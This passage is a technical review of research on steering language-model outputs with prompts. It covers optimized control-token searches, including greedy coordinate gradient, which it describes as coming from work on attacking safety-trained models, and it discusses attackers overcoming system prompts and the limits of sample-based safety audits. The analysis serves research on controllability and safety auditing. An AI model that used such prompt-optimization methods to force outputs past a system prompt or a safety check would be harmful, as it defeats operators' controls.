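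Epsilon also depends on whether the control tokens go before or after the imposed state $x_0$. If a model's next token depends only on the last token of the context, control tokens placed before $x_0$ never change its output, so epsilon stays at its starting value however large $k$ is. In the same model, a single control token placed after $x_0$ is enough to reach every next token that the model ever produces. Transformers fall between these extremes. A control token placed before $x_0$ changes how a transformer processes $x_0$, because the processing of each token depends on the tokens before it, while a control token placed after $x_0$ leaves that processing unchanged. An epsilon measured with one order therefore doesn't apply to the other.

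### Why measured values are too high

For a real model, a search gives only an inner estimate of the reachable set. If $S^k(x_0)$ is the set of outputs for which the search found a prompt, then $S^k(x_0) \subseteq R_y^k(x_0)$, and so the measured share of failures satisfies

$$\hat{\epsilon}(k) \geq \epsilon(k)$$

on the tested pairs. The overestimate is harmless for someone who wants to show that a model is controllable, because a better search can only strengthen the case. For someone who wants to show that a model is safe, it goes in the wrong direction.

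The measurement can miss reachable targets even for $k = 1$, where Bhargava and colleagues try every token in the vocabulary. Their procedure as printed keeps the control token that gives the target its highest probability, but that token doesn't always make the target the model's most likely next token. Suppose one control token raises the target to 40% while another output stands at 50%, and a second control token raises the target only to 30% but leaves every other output below 25%. The procedure keeps the first control token, although only the second reaches the target. Checking the most likely next token after every trial would fix this without extra runs of the model.

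### How much a low epsilon supports the view

The definition lets the controller choose a new prompt for each pair, after seeing both the imposed state and the target. Suppose a dataset pairs two imposed states with the same target, and each pair has a prompt that works, but no prompt works for both. Epsilon is zero, yet any single prompt fails on at least half of the pairs. A company writing a system prompt faces this limitation because it must choose one prompt before it knows what users will type. A low epsilon is more relevant to an attacker who already knows the text to overcome, or to a program that can read the user's message before it writes a prompt.

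The measure also doesn't account for how probable a prompt makes the target. Under greedy decoding, a target counts as reached once it is the most probable token, even if its probability is only 9%. A service that samples would produce it about 9 times in 100. Soatto and colleagues require a probability close to 1, so by their standard such a target is not under control. Bhargava and colleagues list as an open problem whether a prompt can bring the whole next-token distribution close to a chosen one.

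Another open problem on their list is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Nosrati and colleagues show how the definition can accommodate this by having the readout take the last $r$ tokens after the model has generated more than $r$ of them. The experiments behind the view read the token immediately after the context. Reading later could make the reachable set larger or smaller, because the prompt then influences the answer partly through the intermediate text.

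Bhargava and colleagues conclude that a model's behavior depends on the sophistication of its prompt and not only on its weights. This is true in that different prompts lead to different outputs, but the weights, the imposed state and the decoding rule together determine which outputs are reachable, and a prompt can only select among them. If further training removes a target from the set of outputs reachable with ten tokens, no ten-token prompt will produce it. A low epsilon shows that training has left most of the tested targets reachable, and each target in these experiments was a single token.

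## The view that control by prompting is partial and unreliable

Bhargava and colleagues let the controller search for a new token string for every target. Most people instead ask a language model for what they want in an ordinary sentence, and say so if the reply is wrong. Cheng and colleagues studied this second kind of control by asking small language models for outputs with simple properties, such as an even number or a text of a given formality. They found that such requests often fail from some starting point.

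They argue that people who try to control generative models usually assume three things: that some input produces the desired output (reachability), that this works wherever the conversation starts (controllability), and that the output follows the request (which they call calibration). A model can have the first two properties without the third.

### The dialogue process

In a dialogue process, time counts turns of a conversation. The imposed state $x_0$ is the text that opens it, $u_t$ is a message from the user, and $x_t$ is the model's reply at turn $t$:

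$$x_t = \phi(x_{t-1}, \dots, x_0;\; u_{t-1}, \dots, u_0), \qquad y_t = h(x_t)$$

Here $\phi$ is the model together with its decoding rule, and the readout $h$ measures one property of the reply, such as its length in characters. Reachability and controllability are defined as before, except that the targets are values of $h$ and the control input is a sequence of $t$ messages. For controllability, the same $t$ has to work for every value and every imposed state.

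The definition allows the user to send any messages, but in the experiments the user can choose only which value to request. The first message is a fixed template with a slot for that value, for example a request for a story that is 25.65% formal. If the reply misses the requested value, the user sends a second template that gives the requested value and the value the model produced, and asks the model to try again.

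### Tolerances and rare outputs

A separate neural network scores the formality of each reply between 0 and 1. There are only countably many possible replies, so most numbers in that range are not the score of any text, and no model could reach them exactly. Cheng and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance $\gamma$. The $\gamma$-quantized reachable set is

$$R^\gamma(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t) = \{\tilde{y} \in \mathcal{Y} : |y_t - \tilde{y}| \leq \gamma \text{ for some } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U}\}$$

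where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of allowed messages and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the range of the property. The experiments use $\gamma = 0.1$, so a reply that scores 0.34 makes every value from 0.24 to 0.44 count as reached. This is generous: five replies with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the whole scale.

A second relaxation deals with rare outputs, which a sample of any practical size may miss. The experimenter chooses a probability distribution over control inputs and divides the range into $N$ bins of width $\gamma$. The p-approximation of the reachable set keeps only the bins that a reply falls into with probability at least $p$. Categories such as "odd" and "even" are already discrete, so they serve as the bins.

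In the three-token model from the first section, suppose the experimenter randomly picks one of the 13 prompts of at most two tokens, and only "b c" yields the token a. The probability of getting a is then 1/13, or 7.7%, so a belongs to the p-approximation for $p = 0.05$ but not for $p = 0.1$, although a prompt for it exists in both cases.

### How many samples one imposed state needs

To estimate a reachable set, the experimenter draws $m$ control inputs independently, runs the conversations and collects the measured values. Theorem 1 guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the collected set contains the whole p-approximation if

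$$m \geq \max\left(N, \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

If a bin has probability at least $p$, then $m$ samples all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such bins, so the probability of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the second term. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so the bound holds for any model and decoding rule.

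With $N = 10$ bins, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is $\ln(0.005)/\ln(0.95) \approx 103.3$, so 104 samples are enough. To test this, Cheng and colleagues generated 10,000 replies from one model, Gemma3-4B, treated their distribution as the true one, and repeated the estimate 200 times. With 104 samples, the estimate contained the p-approximation in more than the guaranteed 95% of runs. About 40 samples would have been enough here.

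As long as $p$ stays fixed, the number of bins has little effect on the number of samples required, which rises only to 149 with 100 bins. But at most $1/p$ bins can each have probability $p$ or more, so at $p = 0.05$ the guarantee never covers more than 20 of them. Controlling three properties at once, with ten bins each, involves 1,000 combinations, and the guarantee can cover them all only if $p$ is 0.001 or less. At $p = 0.001$, each imposed state requires 9,899 samples.

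Lowering $p$ generally requires many more samples. For a test of whether prompts can keep a model's toxicity score within a chosen range, with 8 bins and $p = 0.001$, the paper reports a requirement of 2,204 samples. The theorem's formula gives 5,073. The smaller number results from using a base-10 logarithm in the numerator and a natural logarithm in the denominator.

### The α-controllable set

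Since nobody can test every imposed state, Cheng and colleagues accept a value if it is reachable from most of them. Let $\mu(y)$ be the share of imposed states whose p-approximation contains $y$. The α-controllable set is

$$C^\alpha = \{y : \mu(y) \geq 1 - \alpha\}$$

In their example, a conversation can open in four ways, and the user asks for sentences of one to ten words. Each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 is reachable from exactly three openings. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the α-controllable set is {2, 3, 5, 8}. The opening that fails may be different for each length, so there may be no single opening from which all four lengths are reachable.

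The estimate $\hat{C}$ is the intersection of the reachable sets found from $k$ randomly drawn imposed states. Theorem 2 concerns values that are in the estimate but don't belong in the α-controllable set. According to the theorem, their weight under $\mu$ stays below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$ if

$$k \geq \frac{\ln(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\delta_R$ is the accepted chance of error for each reachable set, and $\delta_C$ is the accepted chance of an unlucky draw of imposed states. This $\epsilon$ is not the share of unreachable targets from the previous section. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = \delta_C = 0.05$, the formula gives $\ln(0.0025)/\ln(0.9) \approx 56.9$, so 57 imposed states are needed. A value reachable from fewer than 90% of imposed states would pass 57 independent tests with a probability below $0.9^{57}$, or about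 0.25%.

The factor $(1-\delta_R)^k$ makes the combined guarantee much harder to achieve. If the experimenter keeps $\delta_R = 0.05$ and takes 104 samples from each of the 57 imposed states, the overall confidence is $0.95 \times 0.95^{57}$, or about 5%. Bringing the second factor back to 0.95 requires lowering $\delta_R$ to about 0.0009 and taking 182 samples per imposed state, and the overall confidence is still only about 90%. To reach 95% overall, the researchers' software searches for the combination of the two error rates that requires the fewest samples. In the formality experiment, this search gave 61 imposed states with 204 samples each, or 12,444 conversations for every model and prompt style.

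The paper states in a footnote that its estimate has no false negatives, meaning that it always contains the whole α-controllable set, but the paper's own example contradicts this. If each of the four openings misses a different one of the four lengths, the intersection of their reachable sets contains none of the lengths, although all four belong to the α-controllable set. A value reachable from 95% of imposed states would remain after 61 intersections only about 4% of the time.

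The bound on false positives also fails as stated. The proof treats each sampled reachable set as exact, but Theorem 1 only ensures that nothing above the threshold is missing, and the samples also include values rarer than $p$. Suppose a value has a probability of 6% from 80% of imposed states and 4% from the rest. At $p = 0.05$, only 80% of imposed states count as reaching it, so it doesn't belong in the set for $\alpha = 0.1$. But 204 samples include a 4% value more than 99.9% of the time, so it almost always remains after all 61 intersections.

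The estimate is safer to read as the set of values that appeared at least once from every tested imposed state. Cheng and colleagues report its size as coverage, the share of the range it includes. A coverage of 1.00 means that each of the 61 imposed states produced every value in the range, within the tolerance. A lower coverage means that, for each missing value, at least one of the 61 states never produced it. That is weaker than showing that more than 10% of all imposed states fail to produce it.

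### Formality in three small models

The main experiment used the instruction-tuned models SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters. A fourth model, Mistral-7B, wrote the conversation openings that served as imposed states. These openings were unrelated to formality, so the experiment didn't include imposed states that conflict with the request, which could make control harder. The researchers drew the requested formality uniformly from 0 to 1, used greedy decoding and let each conversation run for up to five turns. The first message contained the request and, in one of the two conditions, five short example texts labeled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formal.

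Without examples, all three models tended to produce formal text, and none covered the whole scale within five turns, although coverage grew with each turn. With examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached full coverage by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B reached 57%.

Whether examples or feedback helped more depended on the model. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered more of the scale with five examples and one turn than with no examples and five turns, while the reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B.

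The examples may have raised coverage partly because models can copy them. Cheng and colleagues read three of Qwen3-4B's conversations and found that the model tended to take the example closest to the request and change a few words. If the scoring network's scores matched the labels, repeating the five examples word for word would cover 80% of the scale.

Many replies overshot the target formality, even though each feedback message gave both the requested and the measured values. This was especially common when Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B had seen examples. Some conversations converged. When asked for 25.65%, Qwen3-4B first produced a sentence that scored 12.27% and then one that scored 25.24%. But when asked for 96.31%, it kept scoring above 99.6%, and its fifth reply was identical to its second. Those replies were within the ten-point tolerance, so they would count as reaching the target even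 though the model was told they were wrong.

### Calibration

A value is reachable if any allowed request produces it, even a request for something else. Calibration measures whether requesting a value produces that value. Suppose a model answers every request for an odd number with an even one, and vice versa. Both parities are reachable from everywhere, but the model never does what the user asks. A user who knew about the reversal could still control it perfectly by asking for the opposite.

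Cheng and colleagues measure calibration with Spearman's correlation, which shows whether asking for more produces more; Pearson's correlation, which shows how close the relation is to a straight line; and the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between request and result. In the formality task with examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B both had full coverage, but Qwen3-4B followed the requests more closely, with a median error of 0.09 across imposed states. Copying the nearest example would give an average error of about 0.06, again assuming that the scores match the labels.

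Calibration was much worse without examples. In a separate test, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the largest tested, had an average error of about 0.25. The paper compares this with an error of one third for replies of random formality. A more informative comparison is with a model that always writes text with a formality of 0.5, whatever the request, since its average error would also be 0.25.

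### Parity, string length and word length

Three further tasks were to produce an odd or even positive integer, a string of one to ten characters, and a sentence with a given average word length between 2 and 10 letters. The table gives the coverage that Cheng and colleagues report after five turns with five examples, first for greedy decoding and then, in brackets, for sampling.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
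|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.57 (0.68) | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| Parity | 0.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.50 (1.00) |
| String length | 0.40 (0.40) | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.80 (0.80) |
| Average word length | 0.18 (0.51) | 0.07 (0.09) | 0.61 (0.64) |

Success on one task doesn't predict success on another. Gemma3-4B had the highest coverage on string length and word length and tied for highest on formality, but under greedy decoding it missed one of the two parities from at least one opening. Qwen3-4B was perfect on parity but covered only 7% of the word lengths, partly because it often used stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

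The paper notes that SmolLM3-3B usually gave the parity that the user asked for, although its coverage was zero and The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* reports that it "fails completely" at parity. Coverage measures the worst case among the 61 openings, so a model that is right nearly every time can still score zero. SmolLM3-3B scored zero because at least one opening never led to an odd number and at least one never led to an even number.

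With sampling, all three models reached both parities, although they followed requests less faithfully. Both can happen together because a wrong answer still counts as reaching the parity it has. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the decoding rule didn't affect the broad trends, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0.00 to 1.00.

The parity test used two conversations per imposed state and the string-length test used ten, one for each possible request. Under greedy decoding, a repeated request gives the same conversation, so these tests are exhaustive and the reachable sets have no sampling error. A string length is therefore "unreachable" if none of ten nearly identical requests produced it. A user who wanted an odd number could write "Repeat the number 7", but the experiment doesn't allow that message.

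The paper indicates that the sampled runs used the same numbers of conversations. If so, ten per imposed state is far fewer than Theorem 1 requires at $p = 0.05$, and the string lengths missing from those runs may be missing only by chance.

The word-length task has a weaker guarantee for a different reason. A tolerance of 0.1 divides its range into 80 bins, and a model that followed every request exactly would put 1.25% of its replies in each, below the threshold of 5%. The researchers took 450 samples per imposed state, which would include at least one reply from such a bin more than 99% of the time, so the low coverage is probably real. The prompt may have contributed to it, since four of its five examples have average word lengths between 3 and 4, and the fifth, "Stop redistribution!", is labeled 10 although its words average 9 letters. The models did worst when the user asked for long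 words.

### Larger models and image generators

Cheng and colleagues repeated the formality, string-length and word-length tasks without examples on Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Coverage generally rose with size on all three. On formality and string length, calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and changed little among the larger models. On word length, both coverage and calibration jumped at 4 billion.

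The Decoder notes that the study leaves out frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and cautions that improvement with size doesn't mean the problem disappears in them. The results across model sizes are inconclusive on this point. Coverage rises with size, which suggests that larger models would do better on these tasks, but calibration on formality flattens, which gives some reason to doubt that size alone would make them follow a percentage closely. The numbers in the table describe models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and shouldn't be read as estimates for much larger ones.

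The same method works for image generators. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best of four generators, FLUX-s, had correlations above 0.9 between request and result but a median error of 3.5 objects. All four tended to put an object in the center when asked to put it in a corner. FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, produced images across the whole range of color saturation, but the correlation with the requested saturation was below 0.1. The paper's main text calls saturation uncontrollable, while its appendix calls these two generators "theoretically controllable". The appendix is right by the paper's definitions, and the generators fail because they are poorly calibrated.

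### What "unreachable" means here

Sampling gives an inner estimate, so it may miss reachable values. Theorem 1 shows that if a target has probability at least $p$ under the chosen distribution of inputs, the samples will miss it with probability at most $\delta$. They may miss a rarer target even if the experimenter follows the procedure carefully. The theorem therefore does not support the paper's broader claim that a target missing from the estimate is unreachable with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

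Suppose a trillion of Falcon's $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ ten-token prompts led to some output. Random sampling would almost never find one of them, so the output would count as unreachable at any usable value of $p$. A prompt-search algorithm might find one, because it uses the model's responses to decide what to try next. The output would then be reachable as Bhargava and colleagues define it but unreachable as Cheng and colleagues define it, and the two results would not contradict each other.

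The two papers conflict much less than they appear to, because they give the controller very different inputs and set different targets, a single next token in one and a property of a whole reply in the other. GenCtrl doesn't refute Soatto and colleagues either, because their controller may write any meaningful prompt, and the failure of one template doesn't show that other prompts would fail.

Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the chosen inputs, readout and imposed states. The choice of inputs made a large difference in their experiments, where adding five examples to the template raised Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B to full coverage on formality. A better template might do the same for string length. The evidence therefore best supports the practical claim that a plainly worded request can work after one opening and fail after another, even when it asks for something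 as simple as an even number.

The paper also proposes using the method for safety, for example by sorting replies into just two bins, safe and unsafe. An auditor who found no unsafe reply in 104 samples could conclude with at least 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of conversations drawn from the same distribution end in one. To rule out unsafe replies that occur once in a million conversations, the auditor would need about 3.7 million samples for each imposed state. Even then, an attacker, who doesn't draw prompts from that distribution, could use one that produces an unsafe reply.

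## How many next tokens short optimized prompts can reach

The share of next tokens that a short prompt can reach depends strongly on which tokens are targeted. Bhargava and colleagues tested three kinds of target on Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, base models from 2023 trained only to continue text. Prompts of ten or fewer control tokens reached at least 97% of the tokens that actually came next in Wikipedia passages. They reached between 85% and 90% of the tokens that the model ranked among its 75 most likely, but only 46% of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

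### The search for a prompt

For each pair of an imposed state and a target token, the researchers first ran the model with no prompt, then searched for prompts of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens. Once a prompt made the target the most probable next token, they counted the pair as solved and left it out of later rounds.

For one to three control tokens they used greedy back-generation, which builds the prompt from right to left:

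1. Put each token of the vocabulary in turn in front of the text, run the model, and record the target's probability.
2. Keep the token that gives the target its highest probability.
3. Repeat with that token in place, so that the next one goes in front of it.

Adding each token to a prompt takes 65,536 runs of Falcon, one for each token in its vocabulary. This took one to four minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters on one A100 graphics processor. Building a three-token prompt this way takes about 197,000 runs, whereas testing every possible three-token prompt would take 280 trillion.

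At $k = 1$ the search tries every token, so it misses a working prompt only in the case described earlier, where the token that raises the target's probability most doesn't make the target the most likely next token. With two or more tokens, it can also fail because it never revises an earlier choice. In the three-token model from the first section, only the prefix "b c" produces the token a. Back-generation finds this prefix only if it picks c in the first round. If b raises the probability of a more than c does, the search keeps b, tries "a b", "b b" and "c b", and reports a failure.

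For four or more control tokens the researchers switched to greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 in work on attacking safety-trained models. It improves a whole prompt at once:

1. Start with a random prompt of the chosen length.
2. For each position, pick 128 promising replacement tokens. The gradient, which measures how a small change in a token's vector would change the target's probability, supplies the ranking.
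3. Make 768 new prompts, each by changing one random position to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 768 and keep the one that gives the target its highest probability.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 34 rounds.

The gradient is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so the shortlist contains many bad candidates and step 4 has to test them. As printed, the algorithm moves to the best of the 768 new prompts even if the old prompt was better. It also returns the last prompt, which may not be the best one it tried.

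One run tests 34 × 768 = 26,112 prompts. That is fewer than the number of one-token prompts for Falcon, although the search space at $k = 10$ contains about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ prompts. Each of the ten positions starts as a random token and changes only about 3.4 times on average. A run took roughly two minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### The three datasets

The passages came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In the first dataset, the target is the token that follows the imposed state in the article. The second pairs each imposed state with each of the 75 next tokens the model ranks highest. The third pairs Wikitext passages with tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and the researchers had the resources to run it only on Falcon-7b.

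| Targets | Model | Pairs | Reached with k ≤ 10 | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.16% | 0.2 |
| True next token | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.64% | 0.2 |
| True next token | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.00% | 0.8 |
| 75 likeliest tokens | Falcon-7b | 1,875 | 89.39% | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| 75 likeliest tokens | Llama-7b | 1,875 | 85.49% | 0.8 to 7.0 |
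| 75 likeliest tokens | Falcon-40b | 750 | 85.71% | 1.3 to 11.1 |
| Uniformly drawn tokens | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.42% | 2.0 |

The percentages come from Bhargava and colleagues, and the standard errors follow from the sample sizes. Those for the true next tokens and the uniformly drawn ones also rely on the assumption that the pairs are independent.

The second dataset needs a range because it contains few different texts. The 1,875 pairs come from only 25 passages, and the 750 pairs for Falcon-40b come from only ten. If success on one target says nothing about success on another target for the same passage, the lower figure applies. If a passage allows either all of its 75 targets or none of them, there are in effect only 25 or ten observations, and the higher figure applies. The truth lies somewhere between, so it is unclear whether Falcon-7b's lead over Llama-7b on this dataset would hold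 up with other passages. (The figure for Falcon-40b is also not a whole number of pairs out of 750. It matches 642 out of 749, so one pair may be missing.)

Llama-7b's lead over Falcon-7b on the true next tokens is about five standard errors, too large to be chance. But the two models split text into tokens differently, so they had different targets. Bhargava and colleagues mention slightly less controllability for Falcon-40b than for the smaller models. Falcon-40b differs from Falcon-7b by 0.16 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the data show no effect of size between the two Falcon models.

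The 97% also includes many pairs that needed no prompt. The true next token already ranked first without one for 42.1% of pairs with Falcon-7b, 40.3% with Llama-7b and 43.8% with Falcon-40b. Of the pairs that did need a prompt, the search solved 95.1%, 97.7% and 94.7%, respectively. These rates are still high, and they measure how much the prompts achieved better than the 97% does.

All the imposed texts were short. The strings had 8, 10, 16, 22 or 32 tokens including the target, so a ten-token prompt was longer than the imposed text in the shortest strings and about a third as long in the longest. Bhargava and colleagues found that the share of failures rose with the number of imposed tokens. A system prompt can run to hundreds of tokens, and the experiments did not test ten control tokens against a text of that length.

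### How failures decline as the prompt grows

Within the tested range, the logarithm of epsilon falls roughly in a straight line as $k$ increases. Each additional control token therefore solves about the same fraction of the pairs that are still unsolved:

$$\epsilon(k) \approx \epsilon(0)\,\rho^k$$

The values at $k = 0$ and $k = 10$ give the average decay factor. For Falcon-7b, epsilon falls from 0.5792 to 0.0284, so $\rho = (0.0284/0.5792)^{1/10} \approx 0.74$, and each additional prompt token solves on average about 26% of the remaining pairs. The figure is 31% for Llama-7b and 25% for Falcon-40b.

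The rate depends on the targets. For Falcon-7b's 75 most likely tokens, the same calculation gives about 20% per control token, starting from the one target in 75 that is already the most likely next token. For the uniformly drawn tokens, it gives only about 6%. At that rate, a prompt would need around 56 tokens to reach 97% of them, but nobody has shown that the rate holds for prompts that long.

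The average prompt lengths allow a rough check of the straight line. Among solved pairs, Bhargava and colleagues report averages of 1.76 tokens for Falcon-7b, 1.83 for Llama-7b and 1.59 for Falcon-40b. If these averages include the pairs that needed no prompt, a straight line through the endpoints predicts 1.97, 1.81 and 1.94, respectively. Llama-7b fits almost exactly. The Falcon models solved more pairs with very short prompts than the line predicts, so later tokens must have added fewer solved pairs. Extending the line beyond ten tokens would then overestimate how many pairs the Falcon models can solve.

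Part of the decline may come from repeated attempts rather than longer prompts. When greedy coordinate gradient fails with four tokens, the next round starts again from a new random prompt with six. A second attempt with four would probably have solved some of the pairs. If every attempt had the same chance of success regardless of length, the unsolved share would still shrink by a constant factor each round. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to repeat the search several times at one length, which they do not report doing. The algorithm also changes between three and four tokens, which adds another break in the curve.

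This means that the curve describes the search as much as the model.

### Likely and unlikely targets

Targets that are initially less likely tend to need longer prompts, but there are large exceptions. Some extremely unlikely targets needed four or fewer control tokens, while some much likelier ones needed more. For the uniformly drawn targets, Bhargava and colleagues found an even weaker relation between a token's initial rank and the length of the prompt that reached it.

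One reason for caution about this finding is that a plot of prompt lengths can include only targets for which the search found a prompt. More than half of the uniformly drawn targets are therefore missing. If these are mainly the least likely targets, the plot leaves out much of the effect of likelihood.

Comparing the datasets avoids this problem because the comparison includes failures. Falcon-7b's success rate is 89% for tokens among its 75 most likely, but 46% for tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary. The datasets use different passages, but the gap is large even with the higher estimate of sampling error. A token's initial likelihood therefore matters for whether a short search succeeds, though it barely predicts how many tokens a successful prompt will contain.

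### Tokens that can never rank first

The search failed on 330 of the 616 uniformly drawn targets. If these targets are typical, it would fail on about 35,000 of the 65,536 tokens in Falcon's vocabulary. Ten-token prompts vastly outnumber the possible next tokens, so a shortage of prompts can't explain the failures.

Another possible reason is the model's last layer, which can block some tokens from ever ranking first, as the first section explained. Suppose the feature vector that reaches this layer has two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the layer gives four tokens these scores:

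$$x_1, \qquad x_2, \qquad -x_1 - x_2, \qquad 0$$

The first three scores always add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or more. The fourth token can therefore tie for the highest score but never have it alone, whatever the prompt. If the layer adds a constant of 1 to the fourth score, that token scores highest when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both close to zero, but not when they are large.

David Demeter and colleagues identified this weakness in 2020 and found it in small language models. When they compared their approximate test with an exact method, nearly every token it flagged was blocked, but it missed about a third of the blocked tokens. The effect began to fade as they increased the feature vector to 200 entries. With more entries, a token's weight vector is less likely to lie in the middle of the others.

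The larger language models in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, including GPT-2, had no blocked tokens. For each token, the method started from the token's own weight vector and needed fewer than 1.2 steps on average to find a feature vector that put the token first. In a layer with 10,000 tokens and random weights, Grivas and colleagues expect no blocked tokens once the feature vector has more than about 30 entries.

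The 13 translation models with blocked tokens all came from one collection and had feature vectors of 512 entries. Of their 427 blocked tokens, only two were word stems.

It would therefore be very surprising if the last layer blocked tens of thousands of tokens in Falcon-7b. Grivas and colleagues tested neither Falcon nor Llama, but anyone with the weights can run their check without searching for prompts. They checked 150 models in three days on a desktop processor.

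### Barely trained tokens

A token can also be hard to produce because it hardly ever appeared in the model's training text. The tokenizer is often trained on different data from the model, so the vocabulary may contain fragments of usernames or computer code that almost never appear in the model's training text.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain how training affects such tokens. Each step lowers the scores of tokens that are not the correct continuation. A token that is never correct has its score lowered every time, and all such tokens move in a similar direction. The model can then give all of them very low scores in almost any context.

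Land and Bartolo use a model's weights to find candidate under-trained tokens. In models that use the same vectors for input and output, they look for tokens whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as those of known unused tokens. In other models they look for unusually short input vectors, because training may shrink the vector of a token that never appears or leave it close to its small starting value. They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. If a candidate's probability stays below 1% on all of these prompts, they count it as under-trained.

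They typically found that 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary is under-trained, which would be about one to six tokens in a sample of 616 uniformly drawn targets. Even the highest share they found, about 1.6% for Qwen1.5 32B, would give only about ten, compared with 330 failures. For Llama2 7B, they confirmed 20 of the 639 candidates they tested. They did not report a result for Falcon. Their counts also leave out incomplete characters and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text, though a uniform draw can select either kind.

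One test covered the whole usable vocabulary of OLMo v1.7 7B. For 99.6% of the tokens (all but 191 of 49,575), at least one prompt raised the token's probability to 1% or more. That threshold is well below what would make a token the most likely next one, and the prompts had no imposed text to overcome.

But under-training is a matter of degree, and a token that appeared a few hundred times may pass this test and still be hard to force after a passage that makes other tokens more likely. Common tokens make up a small part of any vocabulary, so sampling tokens uniformly mostly yields rare ones. Rarity could contribute to many more failures than one would estimate from the strict count.

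### A short search

That leaves two main explanations for most of the failures. Either no prompt of up to ten tokens works, or one exists and the search missed it. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation applies, but the search probably missed some prompts because it used only one random start and 34 rounds for each longer prompt length.

In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) looked for prompts that make the whole next-token distribution match a chosen target, which Bhargava and colleagues had listed as an open problem. Their prompts were five tokens long, with no imposed text after them, and consisted of either real tokens (a hard prompt) or arbitrary vectors (a soft prompt). Each search ran for up to 500 passes and stopped early if 20 passes brought no improvement.

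They measured the mismatch between the target distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

If the target puts all its probability on one token $y$, the mismatch reduces to $-\log q(y)$, which is close to zero only when the model gives $y$ a probability close to 1. With soft prompts, Llama3.2-1B had almost no mismatch for such concentrated targets. Wang and colleagues built the targets from random scores, so the favored tokens were arbitrary. The model's last layer evidently did not prevent these tokens from ranking first.

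Hard prompts generally did worse, perhaps because real tokens can't produce the necessary internal vectors, or because searching over tokens is harder than adjusting vectors continuously. Results also varied considerably between random starting points, so Wang and colleagues usually tried five and kept the best. A search with one starting point per length, like that of Bhargava and colleagues, therefore probably misses some prompts.

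Two experiments would help decide the matter. The first is to repeat the search for the 330 failures with ten fresh starts each at $k = 10$, which would take about 110 hours on one A100, judging by the reported running time. If the success rate kept climbing, the 46% would mainly reflect a weak search.

The second is to test the search on targets known to be reachable. An experimenter could put a random ten-token prompt in front of a passage, record the model's next token, and see whether the search finds any prompt that produces it. The failure rate would directly measure how often the search misses, at least for targets that random prompts produce. Wang and colleagues constructed some of their targets similarly, by running the model on random tokens and using the resulting distribution. Hard prompts matched these distributions better than they matched artificial distributions with the same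 entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread.

Their results also show that putting a chosen token first is one of the easier forms of control. The mismatch was small for very concentrated and very even distributions, but larger in between. One likely reason is that the last layer computes more than 100,000 scores from a much shorter feature vector, so it can't set them all independently. Randomly initialized models showed the same pattern, which suggests training is not the cause. A developer who wants a model to choose evenly among a few hundred specific words may therefore find no prompt that works, even if short prompts can force each word individually.

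### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the next-token experiment on later models. In a 2026 survey, Nosrati and colleagues call the measurement challenging because the space of states is large and has no useful structure. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) covers 17 open models, including chat versions, but it examines which words optimized prompts contain and finds that nouns are usually the largest group.

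The 97% and 46% figures therefore apply to base models from 2023. Later models differ in ways that could raise or lower them. Several of the models that Land and Bartolo examined have vocabularies of 100,000 to 256,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary gives the controller more possible prompts of the same length, but it also adds rare tokens to the list of targets.

Training a model to follow instructions may make some forms of control harder. In a small case study, Wang and colleagues tried to get models to assign equal probabilities to 100 randomly chosen words of one type, such as nouns or verbs. The instruction-tuned versions of three models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, consistently matched this target less closely than their base versions did. The models are small and the task differs from forcing a single token, but the result is a reason not to assume that a figure measured on a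 base model also holds for the chat model built from it.

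## How far control tokens can move a self-attention layer

Searches can show that an output is reachable, but they can't rule one out. For a single self-attention layer, Bhargava and colleagues prove in their Self-Attention Control Theorem that a desired output is unreachable if the imposed text alone moves the layer's output too far from it for $k$ control tokens to correct.

### Queries, keys and values

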